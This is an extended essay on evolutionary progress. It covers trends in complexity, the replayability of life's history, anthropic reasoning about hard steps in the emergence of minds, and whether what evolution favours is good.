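McShea measured complexity in backbones. A fish may have forty vertebrae that are nearly alike, whereas a mammal has distinct neck, back and hip vertebrae. He took five linear measurements and one angle on each vertebra, then calculated how much the vertebrae within a single spine differed from one another. A spine of identical vertebrae scores zero, the lowest possible score. The first fishes were close to zero, so backbones had little room to become simpler.

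He then looked at mammals. According to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*, he measured about thirty modern species. They came from five groups (squirrels, camels, whales, pangolins, and ruminants such as deer). Discover's *Onward and Upward?* reports that about thirty million years separated the ancestors from the descendants. He used six measurements and three ways of calculating the differences, which gave ninety comparisons across the five groups. Most showed no significant change. Gould reports 24 significant changes, but the 13 decreases and 9 increases he lists add up to 22. Skew within subgroups averaged −0.19, slightly toward simplicity but not significantly different from zero.

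These results fit a passive trend, but they can't exclude a modest push toward complexity. If each change had a 55 per cent chance of being an increase, 22 independent changes would include nine or fewer increases about one time in eight. The changes were not independent either, because many of them came from the same spines. In the model above, a 55 per cent chance of increase is enough to move lineages away from the wall and raise the average to 1,000. A push too small for McShea to detect in five groups of mammals could, over a long enough time, account for most of the history of complexity.

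Later work on the same bones examined whether the increase in complexity came from random variation or from processes that actively drove it. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) tested seven hypotheses in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column*. They report in *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* that the data easily ruled out a gradual and steady increase. Complexity rose in distinct steps. The Stephanie Pierce Lab links the major leaps to increases in aerobic capacity, first in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals came, and later in the northern branch of placental mammals. If that link holds, selection for a more active life made backbones more complex at particular times, rather than constantly or by chance.

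Ammonites had been a classic example of increasing complexity because the seams where their shells' internal walls met the outer wall were nearly straight in early ammonites and extremely twisted in some later ones. George Boyajian and Tim Lutz measured the seams of 615 genera by fractal dimension, which is 1 for a straight line and approaches 2 for a line so convoluted that it almost fills a surface. The values ranged from just over 1.0 to just over 1.6. Gould reports that Boyajian and Lutz found no bias toward twistier seams once the group had left its starting point.

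In a review of *Full House*, Rocha (1998) found Gould's view highly plausible but called this kind of evidence anecdotal at best, because the fossils are so limited. His caution was justified. Ten years later, Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills published evidence against Gould's view from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and barnacles. They measured how many types of limb each animal had and how much the limbs differed. When they matched extinct groups from more than 250 million years ago with living relatives, the living ones were more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases in complexity were equally likely, at least 10 increases would occur about once in fifty tries, and at least 11 about once in several hundred. The study excluded parasites such as *Sacculina*, but among free-living crustaceans the trend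 was probably driven.

### Arms races

Richard Dawkins reviewed Gould's *Full House* for the journal *Evolution* in 1997. He agreed that ranking living things by their resemblance to us is vain, but he thought Gould had overlooked a better meaning of progress. Dawkins defined progress as a lineage's cumulative improvement in its fit to its own way of life, as it gains more and more features that work together. An eye needs a lens, a light-sensitive layer and nerves that suit each other, and random wandering would never assemble them. Selection must have kept one improvement after another, so in that sense the evolution of any complicated organ is driven.

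Arms races can keep such improvement going for a long time. As gazelles become faster, slow cheetahs starve, and the faster cheetahs that survive catch the slowest gazelles. A climate may cool and then warm again, but an animal's enemies keep changing in the direction that hurts it. Gould accepted this on a local scale. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he cited the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij's evidence that crabs' claws and the shells of the snails they eat have both become stronger over time.

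Wright used arms races to answer Gould in *Nonzero* and in a 1999 *New Yorker* article. The wall and gutter in Gould's drunkard's walk stay fixed, but a species lives among other species that are also evolving. When some become more complex, others may need to become more complex to eat or escape them. In the model, this means that the chance of a step towards greater complexity rises with the complexity of a lineage's neighbours. Bacteria could then stay as they were while animals came under growing pressure to become more complex. This is a good reply because the persistence of bacteria, which Gould emphasised, then doesn't settle whether the increase in animal complexity was driven.

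However, an arms race makes its participants better at fighting each other, which may or may not involve more parts. A shell can get thicker, for example, without gaining any. The longest arms race on Earth is probably the one between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. It has given bacteria some elaborate chemical defences, including enzymes that cut up viral DNA, but after about three billion years they are still single cells. Arms races also end when further improvements would harm an organism's survival and reproduction more than they help, or when a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact drives both sides extinct.

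Dawkins expected evolutionary arms races to produce progress over moderate stretches of time, with mass extinctions forcing new groups to start again. He attributed progress on the longest timescale to rare inventions such as sex, multicellular bodies and segmented bodies, which opened up new possibilities.

### Larger wholes

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined several of these inventions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Separate self-copying genes joined into chromosomes. Bacteria that lived inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies. Each time, things that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. This is complexity in McShea's sense of nested levels, and the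 maximum number of levels has undoubtedly increased.

These transitions are hard to reverse. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus, so they can no longer live alone, and a worker honeybee can't found a colony by herself. A lineage that has made such a transition seldom returns to a simpler form, so complexity rises over time even if the transitions are rare accidents.

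Lineages sometimes become simpler. Myxozoans, parasites of fish, descend from relatives of the jellyfish but now have only a handful of cells. One contagious cancer is a line of dog cells that has lived as a single-celled parasite for thousands of years, passing from dog to dog.

Despite listing these transitions, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do. Only a handful of transitions have occurred in four billion years, which is too few for any of McShea's tests. Wright could fairly say that cooperation explains why the larger wholes succeeded once they existed. But to say that evolution tends to produce them, he would need to know how often the opportunity arose and no larger whole formed.

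### Parts that drift apart

McShea himself came to believe in an unusual kind of push toward complexity. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that parts tend to become different from each other unless something stops them. They compared this to a new picket fence. One picket fades in the sun, another loses a chip of paint, a third begins to rot, and after some years no two are alike.

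Suppose an animal starts with a row of identical parts, and each part changes randomly and independently, with a variance of σ² per generation. After t generations, the expected variance among the parts is σ²t. This variance keeps growing even though nothing favours difference, because there are far more ways for the parts to differ than to be identical.

This can be consistent with McShea's own finding that mammal backbones show no bias, because selection can keep parts from changing, as he and Brandon acknowledged. The tendency toward complexity also depends on where a lineage starts. If two vertebrae are identical, any independent change will make them differ. If they already differ a great deal, the next small change is about as likely to make them more alike as less alike. Most lineages near the minimum should therefore become more complex, while lineages like the mammals, whose vertebrae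 are already very different, should split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Leonore Fleming and McShea found some support for the idea in laboratory fruit flies, where mutants tended to have more kinds of parts than normal flies.

McShea and Brandon's theory gives progressivists a driven trend toward complexity, but probably not the kind of complexity they want. Complexity here means only that parts differ. A fly with one crumpled wing is more complex than a fly with two good ones, and a junk heap is more complex than a brick wall. If the theory is right, selection often prevents this sort of complexity.

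### A law of increasing functional information?

In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law that covers stars and minerals as well as life. Like Spencer, they wanted one principle for the whole of nature, but they had a quantity to go with it. Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do something at least as well as a given one does:

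I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform the function at that level or better.

Suppose the function is sticking to a certain molecule, and the arrangements are strands of RNA ten letters long. RNA has four letters, so there are 4^10 possible strands, or about a million. If 1,024 of them stick at least weakly, the fraction that do, F, is 1 in 1,024, and a weak binder has 10 bits of functional information. If only one strand sticks very strongly, it has 20 bits. Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many different arrangements of it undergo selection for one or more functions.

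The definition of functional information makes the law close to a truism for living things. If selection finds strands that stick better, fewer strands will be as good as the best so far, so F falls and I rises. The law leaves open how long selection will go on finding better ones. Somebody also has to specify the function being measured. As the tapeworm lost its gut, its functional information presumably rose for living in an intestine and collapsed for living in a pond. Wong and colleagues offer some very general functions, such as persisting and generating novelty, which let them include minerals and stars. But functions this broad do little to explain why a dandelion has more kinds of parts than a diamond.

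Critics have also complained that nobody can calculate the quantity for anything complicated. Philip Ball reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that this is true even of a single cell, and that Hazen thought people could still use the concept without exact numbers. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein objected in 2024 that evolution is not driven toward increasing information and complexity. The idea is useful for RNA strands in a test tube, where researchers can measure it, but as a law of nature it has not yet produced a prediction about the history of life that could turn out wrong.

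### Did Gould revive a settled question?

The biologist George Williams suggested in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that there may be a limit to how much information selection can maintain. Selection adds some information in every generation, and random processes such as mutation destroy some. The more information a lineage has stored, the more it loses, so at some point losses should match gains. If selection adds a bits per generation and a fraction m of the stored information is lost, the total levels off at a/m. With a gain of one bit and a loss of one part in 10,000, the limit is 10,000 bits, and a lineage with more than that would lose information until it fell to the limit. Williams thought that everything above the level of the simpler invertebrates might have been near the limit since about the Cambrian period.

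Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, used this passage to attack Gould in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* (2007). He wrote that Williams had refuted the belief in ever-growing complexity thirty years before *Full House*, and that biologists had accepted his argument. In Yudkowsky's account, Gould then wrote as if they still held the old belief so that he could pose as the man who corrected them. He said that Gould "stole Williams's chaos", meaning the confusion Williams had already cleared up rather than his answer to it, and called this the moral equivalent of scientific fraud.

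The charge requires that serious biologists had given up the belief by 1996, and they had not. In a survey, McShea (1996) described a near consensus that complexity has increased. He listed Ayala, John Bonner and others writing in the 1980s and 1990s among the biologists who shared the impression of a general trend, and Williams among the sceptics. Gould also quotes Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1992 that progress is "a property of the evolution of life as a whole". Wilson was one of the most eminent biologists alive, and Yudkowsky supports his own case by quoting a list of major evolutionary biologists critical of Gould that includes Wilson.

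Williams and Gould also made different arguments. Williams proposed an upper limit, while Gould proposed a lower limit with open space above it. Williams was tentative, writing only that organisms "may have much the same amounts" of information. Gould cites Williams on the difference between what selection favours and its side effects, credits the palaeontologist Steven Stanley with the argument about walls and body size, and relies openly on McShea. He says in his preface that others have said these things before. It is fair to complain that the same preface advertises a "novel argument", which could easily give readers an inflated idea of Gould's originality, but this isn't fraud.

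Yudkowsky also quoted Maynard Smith's remark that other evolutionary biologists found Gould's ideas too confused to be worth bothering with. Maynard Smith wrote this in 1995, before *Full House* came out, so he can't have been judging that book.

The best point in Yudkowsky's post is an objection he made in passing, that a lineage far below Williams's ceiling will gain adaptations faster than it loses them, so its complexity is not a random walk. The arithmetic above supports him and implies a driven trend early in the history of life that faded as lineages approached the ceiling. It is hard to say whether that happened, and the amount of information in the genes is a different measure from the number of kinds of parts. One commenter pointed out that there are many concepts of complexity, and that complexity could still be rising under some of them. Yudkowsky replied that Williams had dealt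 with more than one, including complexity of bodily form.

### The trends, measure by measure

The evidence supports different verdicts for different measures.

| What changed | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of floating foraminifera | Passive | Descendants were as often smaller as larger |
| Twistiness of ammonite seams | Probably passive | No bias once they had left the minimum |
| Claws of crabs and shells of their prey | Driven, locally | Each side's improvements put pressure on the other |
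| Size of marine animals | Driven | Large-bodied classes branched more |
| Types of limb in free-living crustaceans | Probably driven | Nearly all the matched pairs went the same way |
| Differences among mammal vertebrae | Undecided | McShea's sample was small, and later work found jumps |
| Number of nested levels | Undecided | There have been too few transitions to test |
| Functional information of whole organisms | Undecided | Nobody can measure it |
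| Greatest complexity of any organism | Undecided | Passive spreading would be enough, but doesn't exclude a push |

Gould was right that the last of these trends could occur without a push, but he was too quick to conclude that there wasn't one. The driven trends in the table, however, concern particular groups and features, and two of them are not about complexity. Nobody has yet measured an upward push across life as a whole. A progressivist can reasonably say that something favoured more kinds of limbs in crustaceans, but would need a separate argument to extend that claim to minds.

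## Would minds like ours evolve again?

Evolution could reliably produce minds even if nothing pushes life as a whole toward greater complexity, because random spreading might reach the same forms every time. So the progressivist's third claim, that complexity and mind would rise again in a second history of life, needs its own evidence.

### The tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale and letting it run again. The Burgess Shale is a bed of rock in British Columbia that preserves the soft parts of sea animals from about 508 million years ago. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his conclusion about a million such replays: "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

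Gould relied on the work of the palaeontologist Harry Whittington and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris, who had reconstructed some very odd animals. *Opabinia* had five eyes and a flexible snout that ended in a claw, and *Hallucigenia* appeared to walk on stilts. Gould thought that many of these animals belonged to no known major group and that Cambrian seas held a wider range of body designs than the seas do now. Most of the designs then died out. He could find nothing wrong with the ones that disappeared, and he doubted that an expert alive at the time could have predicted which would survive. One of the rarer fossils is *Pikaia*, a small swimmer with a stiffening rod along its back, which Gould took to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its line had died out too, fish and people would never have evolved.

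Blount and colleagues note that Gould used two versions of the experiment without separating them. In one, the replay starts from exactly the same conditions, so only chance within evolution, such as the order in which mutations arise, can change the outcome. In the other, he altered some small thing at the start and asked how far the effects would spread. His argument about *Pikaia* relies mostly on the second version.

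Later work has made the Burgess animals less strange. In 1991, Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang used Chinese fossils to show that Conway Morris had drawn *Hallucigenia* upside down. What he took for legs were spines on its back, and most palaeontologists now place the animal near the living velvet worms. *Opabinia* is now classed as an early relative of the arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills compared Cambrian arthropods with living ones in 1992 and found about the same range of body forms in both. Palaeontologists have also found several kinds of fishlike animals in Chinese rocks some ten million years older than the Burgess Shale, so the survival of the vertebrate lineage probably never depended on *Pikaia*.

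These revisions removed Gould's best evidence that life started with an unmatched variety of designs and lost most of it. They did less damage to his claim that luck decided which animals survived. *Opabinia* could be a cousin of the arthropods and still have died out by chance, in a way that wouldn't be repeated if evolution ran again. But nobody has shown that the survivors were lucky. Gould inferred it because he couldn't see what was wrong with the animals that died out, which is weak evidence when nobody has observed those animals alive.

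### Many routes, few destinations

Conway Morris, whose reconstructions Gould had praised at length, became his best-known opponent. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued from convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer, though their last common ancestor had at most simple light-sensitive spots. An animal much like a wolf evolved among Australia's marsupials. Conway Morris concluded that only a few ways of living work well and that selection repeatedly produces them. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount 2017) quotes his summary that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), Conway Morris points out that single-celled organisms converge too, since bacteria and archaea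 evolved their whip-like rotary motors separately.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from anoles, small lizards of the Caribbean. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, the anoles that run near the ground have long legs, while those that creep along twigs have short ones. As Blount describes, the same set of types evolved separately on each island, rather than evolving once and then spreading. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found that the twig anoles of one island are usually more closely related to the other anoles there than to twig anoles elsewhere.

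But a long list of such cases can't show how predictable evolution is, because nobody keeps a list of the cases where evolution didn't repeat itself. Whether a case counts as a repeat also depends on how the outcome is described. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live inside wood. The woodpecker digs them out with its beak, and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Evolution repeated itself if the predicted outcome is "an animal that gets grubs out of wood", but not if it is "a beak". Likewise, whether minds like ours would evolve again depends on how similar to ours they must be.

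The anoles also started out very similar. Blount and colleagues conclude from the comparative evidence that closely related lineages often evolve in the same way, and that they are more likely to evolve differently the longer they have been separated.

### Twelve flasks

Gould said that nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have since performed small versions of it. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings). Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can revive later. The populations had reached 75,000 generations when Lenski reviewed the experiment in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with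 Escherichia coli*.

The twelve populations mostly evolved alike. All grew faster on glucose and had larger cells, and mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in a gene. Half evolved much higher mutation rates. Even so, most ended up nearly equal in fitness in the flasks. They differed a good deal when researchers gave them other foods.

The broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. Its numbers rose several-fold, and its flask turned cloudy. No other population had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations, although it would have been highly beneficial to all of them.

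The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation in a population that already carried certain others. If the first explanation were right, restarting the population from an early sample would be as likely to produce citrate users as restarting it from a late one.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by restarting the population from 16 points in its frozen history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which puts the chance per cell below roughly one in three trillion. They also found none among another 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Citrate users reappeared only in populations started from clones from generation 20,000 or later. Something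 had happened by then that made the ability easier to evolve, but its later usefulness for eating citrate was not why it happened.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) partly explains the delay, tracing it to competition as well as to missing mutations. Eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful, and their carriers would have outcompeted any citrate user. Those mutations then made a weak ability to eat citrate harmful. It became useful again only after further changes. By then adaptation to glucose had slowed, so a lineage with a slight advantage could survive long enough to improve.

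Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the ability to use citrate is so dependent on history. Their group selected directly for growth on citrate and got citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. This is a good objection to treating the trait as improbable in itself. But their result is compatible with the LTEE's, since bacteria with little else to eat are under much stronger pressure to use citrate than bacteria with glucose. How easily a trait evolves depends on the organism's environment as well as its genes, and in Gould's replay the environment would be different too.

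The experiment covers a short stretch of evolution. At 25 years per human generation, 65,000 generations would be about 1.6 million years, while the Burgess animals lived more than 500 million years ago. Even in so short a time, with identical ancestors in identical flasks, one population in twelve took a different course and changed its own environment by doing so. Over hundreds of millions of years, such differences could accumulate. They could also cancel out, as they did when Lenski's group moved bacteria from the twelve flasks to a different sugar, maltose. The bacteria's fitness varied widely at first but had nearly converged after 1,000 generations.

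### Crows, apes and octopuses

The closest thing we have to a replay of the evolution of minds is intelligence that evolved in separate lineages. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and other members of the crow family remember where and when they hid food. Chimpanzees also make tools. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived over 300 million years ago and presumably did neither. Octopuses, which are molluscs, also use tools and learn quickly. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe the ancestor octopuses share with mammals as probably a tiny marine worm.

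Apes add less to this evidence than crows or octopuses do, because chimpanzees and humans inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor and so can't count as separate cases of its evolution. Comparing apes with crows does show that brains with very different layouts can produce similar abilities.

These cases are a good argument that problem-solving animals would appear in many replays that already contained animals with nerve cells. Crows, apes and octopuses probably all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so we can't use them to estimate how likely nerve cells were to evolve.

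The argument is much weaker for minds capable of science and technology. Octopuses usually live only a year or two, mostly alone, and mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so they can't teach their young. Crows learn from each other, but they haven't built one invention on another over thousands of years, as humans have. Mills and colleagues reply that nearly every ability behind human technology exists in some other lineage, and that the differences are mostly of degree. That may be so, but the degree matters here. Many animals communicate, but only humans have a language that lets them describe a plan in any detail.

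Isolated continents also serve as partial replays of evolution. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that if evolution tended toward humanlike intelligence, it should have produced it on other landmasses as well. Australia has been an island continent for tens of millions of years, but no species there made fire before people arrived. A defender of convergence could answer that the other continents needed more time, that human ancestors got there first, and that no other species is likely to evolve a technological civilisation while we occupy the planet. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the progressivist with only one example of humanlike intelligence evolving.

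### What every observer would see

A progressivist might reply that even our single example suggests evolution is good at producing minds. Life on Earth started with simple cells, survived several mass extinctions, and produced beings who can ask how they got here.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, denies that evolution's past success gives us any good reason to expect more of it. He calls the belief that it does the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. His first objection is that the past success may have been luck, and that an observation selection effect would hide this from us. Such an effect biases our evidence because only histories that produce observers can be observed from within.

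Suppose there are a million planets with life. On a pessimistic hypothesis, 1 in 1,000 of them eventually produces observers, and on an optimistic one, 9 in 10 do. Observers would then exist on 1,000 planets or on 900,000. In either case, all of them would find that every step needed to produce them had occurred on their planet, because planets where a step failed have no observers. Since this finding is certain on both hypotheses, it gives us no reason to prefer either. On Bostrom's reasoning, someone who thought the two equally likely before looking at the history of life should still think so afterwards.

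The argument works only if many planets have life. If only ten did, the chance that observers existed anywhere would be about 1 per cent under the pessimistic hypothesis, while under the optimistic one their existence would be almost certain. The existence of observers would then favour optimism by about 100 to 1. With 10,000 such planets, observers are practically certain to exist under both hypotheses, so their existence no longer favours optimism. The universe is very large, so Bostrom's argument probably meets this condition, but nobody knows how common life is.

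The selection effect also applies mainly to our own line of descent. We wouldn't be here without an unbroken line from the first cells to us. But our existence didn't require intelligent octopuses, since people could have evolved on a planet where every mollusc was no more intelligent than a clam. Carl Shulman and Bostrom made this point in 2012, and it is why convergence is better evidence than the path from bacteria to humans. Convergence may still be somewhat biased evidence, because if planets differ in how strongly they favour intelligence, observers will tend to live on the favourable ones, where intelligent molluscs are more common.

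### Counting observers

Some people deny that our existence is neutral between the two hypotheses. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. If every inhabited planet has the same number of observers, the optimistic hypothesis has 900,000 planets' worth of them and the pessimistic one has 1,000, so the assumption favours optimism by 900 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should then be 99.9 per cent sure of the optimistic one, and someone who had given it a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 90 per cent.

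Bostrom rejected the self-indication assumption in an earlier book, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), because of its consequences. He imagined physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this advice absurd. Defenders of the assumption reply that rival principles have absurd consequences too, and the dispute is still open.

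Even if the self-indication assumption is correct, it helps the progressivist less than the 900 to 1 suggests. It favors universes with more observers, however those observers come about. A universe with 900 million living planets, of which 1 in 1,000 evolves observers, has 900,000 planets with observers. So does a universe with a million living planets, of which 9 in 10 evolve observers. The assumption favors neither universe over the other. It therefore supports the belief that the universe contains many minds, but not necessarily the belief that evolution tends to produce them.

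### Carter's clock

Bostrom thought that looking closely at the details of evolutionary history might get around the selection effect, and cited the physicist Brandon Carter among those who had tried. In 1983 Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve was within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime. The Earth was about 5 billion years old when humans evolved, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter found this odd because biology and the physics of stars seemed to him unrelated.

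Carter compared three possibilities. If observers typically evolve much faster than stars burn out, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If they typically take about as long as a star lasts, that match is a coincidence. If they typically take far longer, they never evolve on nearly all planets, but on the few where they do, they appear late in the star's life, as we did. Carter chose the last possibility and concluded that beings like us are very rare.

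His model supposes that evolution had to pass through a number of hard steps, each with an average waiting time T much longer than the time τ for which a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step within a time t is about t/T. The chance of completing n of them in order is about

(t/T)ⁿ / n!

With T = 50 billion years, n = 5 and 5.6 billion habitable years, this comes to roughly one in seven million. Among the planets that succeed before τ, the share that have succeeded by time t is (t/τ)ⁿ, and the average time of success is τ × n/(n + 1). Success should therefore come, on average, halfway through the habitable period if there is one hard step, two-thirds of the way through if there are two, and five-sixths of the way through if there are five.

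The last two expressions do not contain T. A step that takes 50 billion years on average would look the same to later observers as one that takes 50 trillion, because they exist only where the step happened in time. Timing can therefore suggest the number of hard steps, but not their difficulty.

Carter settled on one or two hard steps because we seemed to have arrived about halfway through the Sun's life. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the evolution of the brain. In more recent climate models, the biosphere lasts only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before heat or a lack of carbon dioxide kills the plants. We would then have arrived between 71 and 82 per cent of the way through the habitable period, for which the formula gives two to five steps. The most popular candidates today are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex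 cells, animals, and humans. Hard steps should also be roughly evenly spaced, and Mills and colleagues calculate that these five are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest.

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) discusses a problem for the model, which implies that we ought to be orbiting a star smaller than the Sun. Such stars are more common and last much longer, and a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁵ = 32 times the chance of completing five hard steps. The problem goes away if planets close to small stars are uninhabitable because one side always faces the star, but nobody knows whether they are.

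### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues think geologists already know of one, which is that the Earth's air was unbreathable for most of its history.

By one estimate, based on the highest settlements on Earth, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. An open fire needs an estimated 88 per cent or so. The air has reliably held that much only since about 400 million years ago, in the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. Before about 2.2 billion years ago, there was too little oxygen even for the first complex cells. On this view, each supposedly hard step may have been fairly easy once conditions allowed it, and humans evolved late because the conditions they needed took so long to arise.

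The five steps are usually called improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Early successes may have died out and left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies about 100 million years ago, separately from the much older event that gave plants theirs. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would believe that such an acquisition had happened only once. A first success can also block later ones by taking the available food and space, or by destroying the conditions that made it possible. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, in which life could not have begun. Humans may have displaced the Neanderthals in a similar way.

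These explanations show that an event that happened only once need not have been improbable, but they don't show that any of the five steps was probable. Mills and colleagues describe their account as a testable alternative, not a refutation. It also depends on how likely the rise of oxygen was. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is one of the five disputed steps, and they accept that on some planets rocks and volcanic gases might absorb it as fast as living things could make it. If a breathable atmosphere is a rare accident, minds like ours would still be improbable, for geological reasons rather than biological ones.

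Oxygen also doesn't explain why humanlike minds took the last 400 million years to evolve, since there was already enough for humans to breathe. If about a billion habitable years remain, we arrived 29 per cent of the way through the period in which humans could breathe. A single hard step that occurs within that period has a 29 per cent chance of occurring by then, so our timing is unremarkable even if humanlike minds were extremely unlikely to evolve. An easy step that usually takes a few hundred million years would fit our timing just as well.

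Telescopes may eventually provide better evidence. Astronomers should find oxygen-rich air on many of the older Earthlike planets if Mills and colleagues are right, but on very few if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

### How much inevitability is left

The evidence for repeatability is strongest for the middle stage. Given animals with nerve cells and a few hundred million years, some would probably become good at solving problems. For the earlier stages, we have only Earth's history, and we wouldn't be here to observe it if those stages had failed. The last stage was the appearance of minds that accumulate knowledge. The evidence leans slightly against its being inevitable, because many clever lineages have existed and only ours is known to have reached it.

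Even Conway Morris claimed less than his reputation suggests. He thought that something like humans was bound to evolve once life was under way on a suitable planet, but that life itself might almost never start. This is why *Life's Solution* is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

Kurzweil concluded from the absence of alien visitors that humans are ahead of any other civilization. Their absence is consistent with minds like ours being rare, but doesn't prove it. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of its age, so visitors have had time to arrive. But such minds might be common and either stay at home or destroy themselves, and astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals.

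Progressivists who say that evolution tends toward mind can therefore cite crows and octopuses as support, but not our own existence. Julian Huxley, who thought that progress depended on a single lineage, was more cautious about this than Teilhard or Wright. The evidence doesn't rule out that minds like ours were likely all along, but it gives little reason to be confident that they were.

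## Is what evolution favours good?

Even if minds like ours were likely all along, a progressivist would still have to show that this is good. Evolution and value could be linked in three ways. "Better" might mean "more evolved". Evolution might cause things that are good for some independent reason, such as happiness or knowledge. Or nature might have a purpose that evolution fulfils.

These links need different kinds of support. The definition needs an argument about what goodness is, the causal claim needs evidence about how well creatures' lives go, and the claim of purpose needs evidence of something in nature that biologists have left out. Kurzweil, for example, offered none of these when he inferred love from order.

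### Fighting the process that made us

In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, T. H. Huxley, who had publicly defended evolution for more than thirty years, argued that it was no guide to conduct. He called the ceaseless change throughout nature "the cosmic process" and said that among living things it takes the form of a struggle for existence. He thought humans had won that struggle through cunning, sociability and curiosity, but also through ruthlessness and ferocity when roused. Once people lived under laws, many of the qualities that had helped their ancestors survive became sins and crimes. Civilised man, he said, even uses "axe and rope" to try to stop the kind of people who were once the fittest from surviving.

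He had drawn a similar contrast in an essay five years earlier. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015) quotes the essay's description of animals "set to fight", with the strongest, swiftest and most cunning surviving to fight again. He wrote in the essay that society differs from nature in having "a definite moral object".

Huxley suspected that people assumed what evolution favours is good because "fittest" sounds like "best". He asked his audience to imagine the northern hemisphere cooling again. Plants might become more and more stunted until the only survivors were lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would be the fittest in that climate, but nobody would think the vegetation had improved.

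Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones had too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He argued that knowing how both evolved gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, he thought biologists might one day explain why people find some things beautiful, but the explanation would not make anything more or less beautiful.

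Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process. He therefore disagreed with the extreme individualists of his day, who doubted whether a community may force its members to contribute to its upkeep, and who expected competition to improve society as it had improved animals. He wanted society to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He also disagreed with the Buddhists and Stoics, who in his view had recognized the evil in the world but tried to escape it by giving up desire. He was hopeful about what people could do, since they had already turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog, but he expected the struggle to last as long as the world did.

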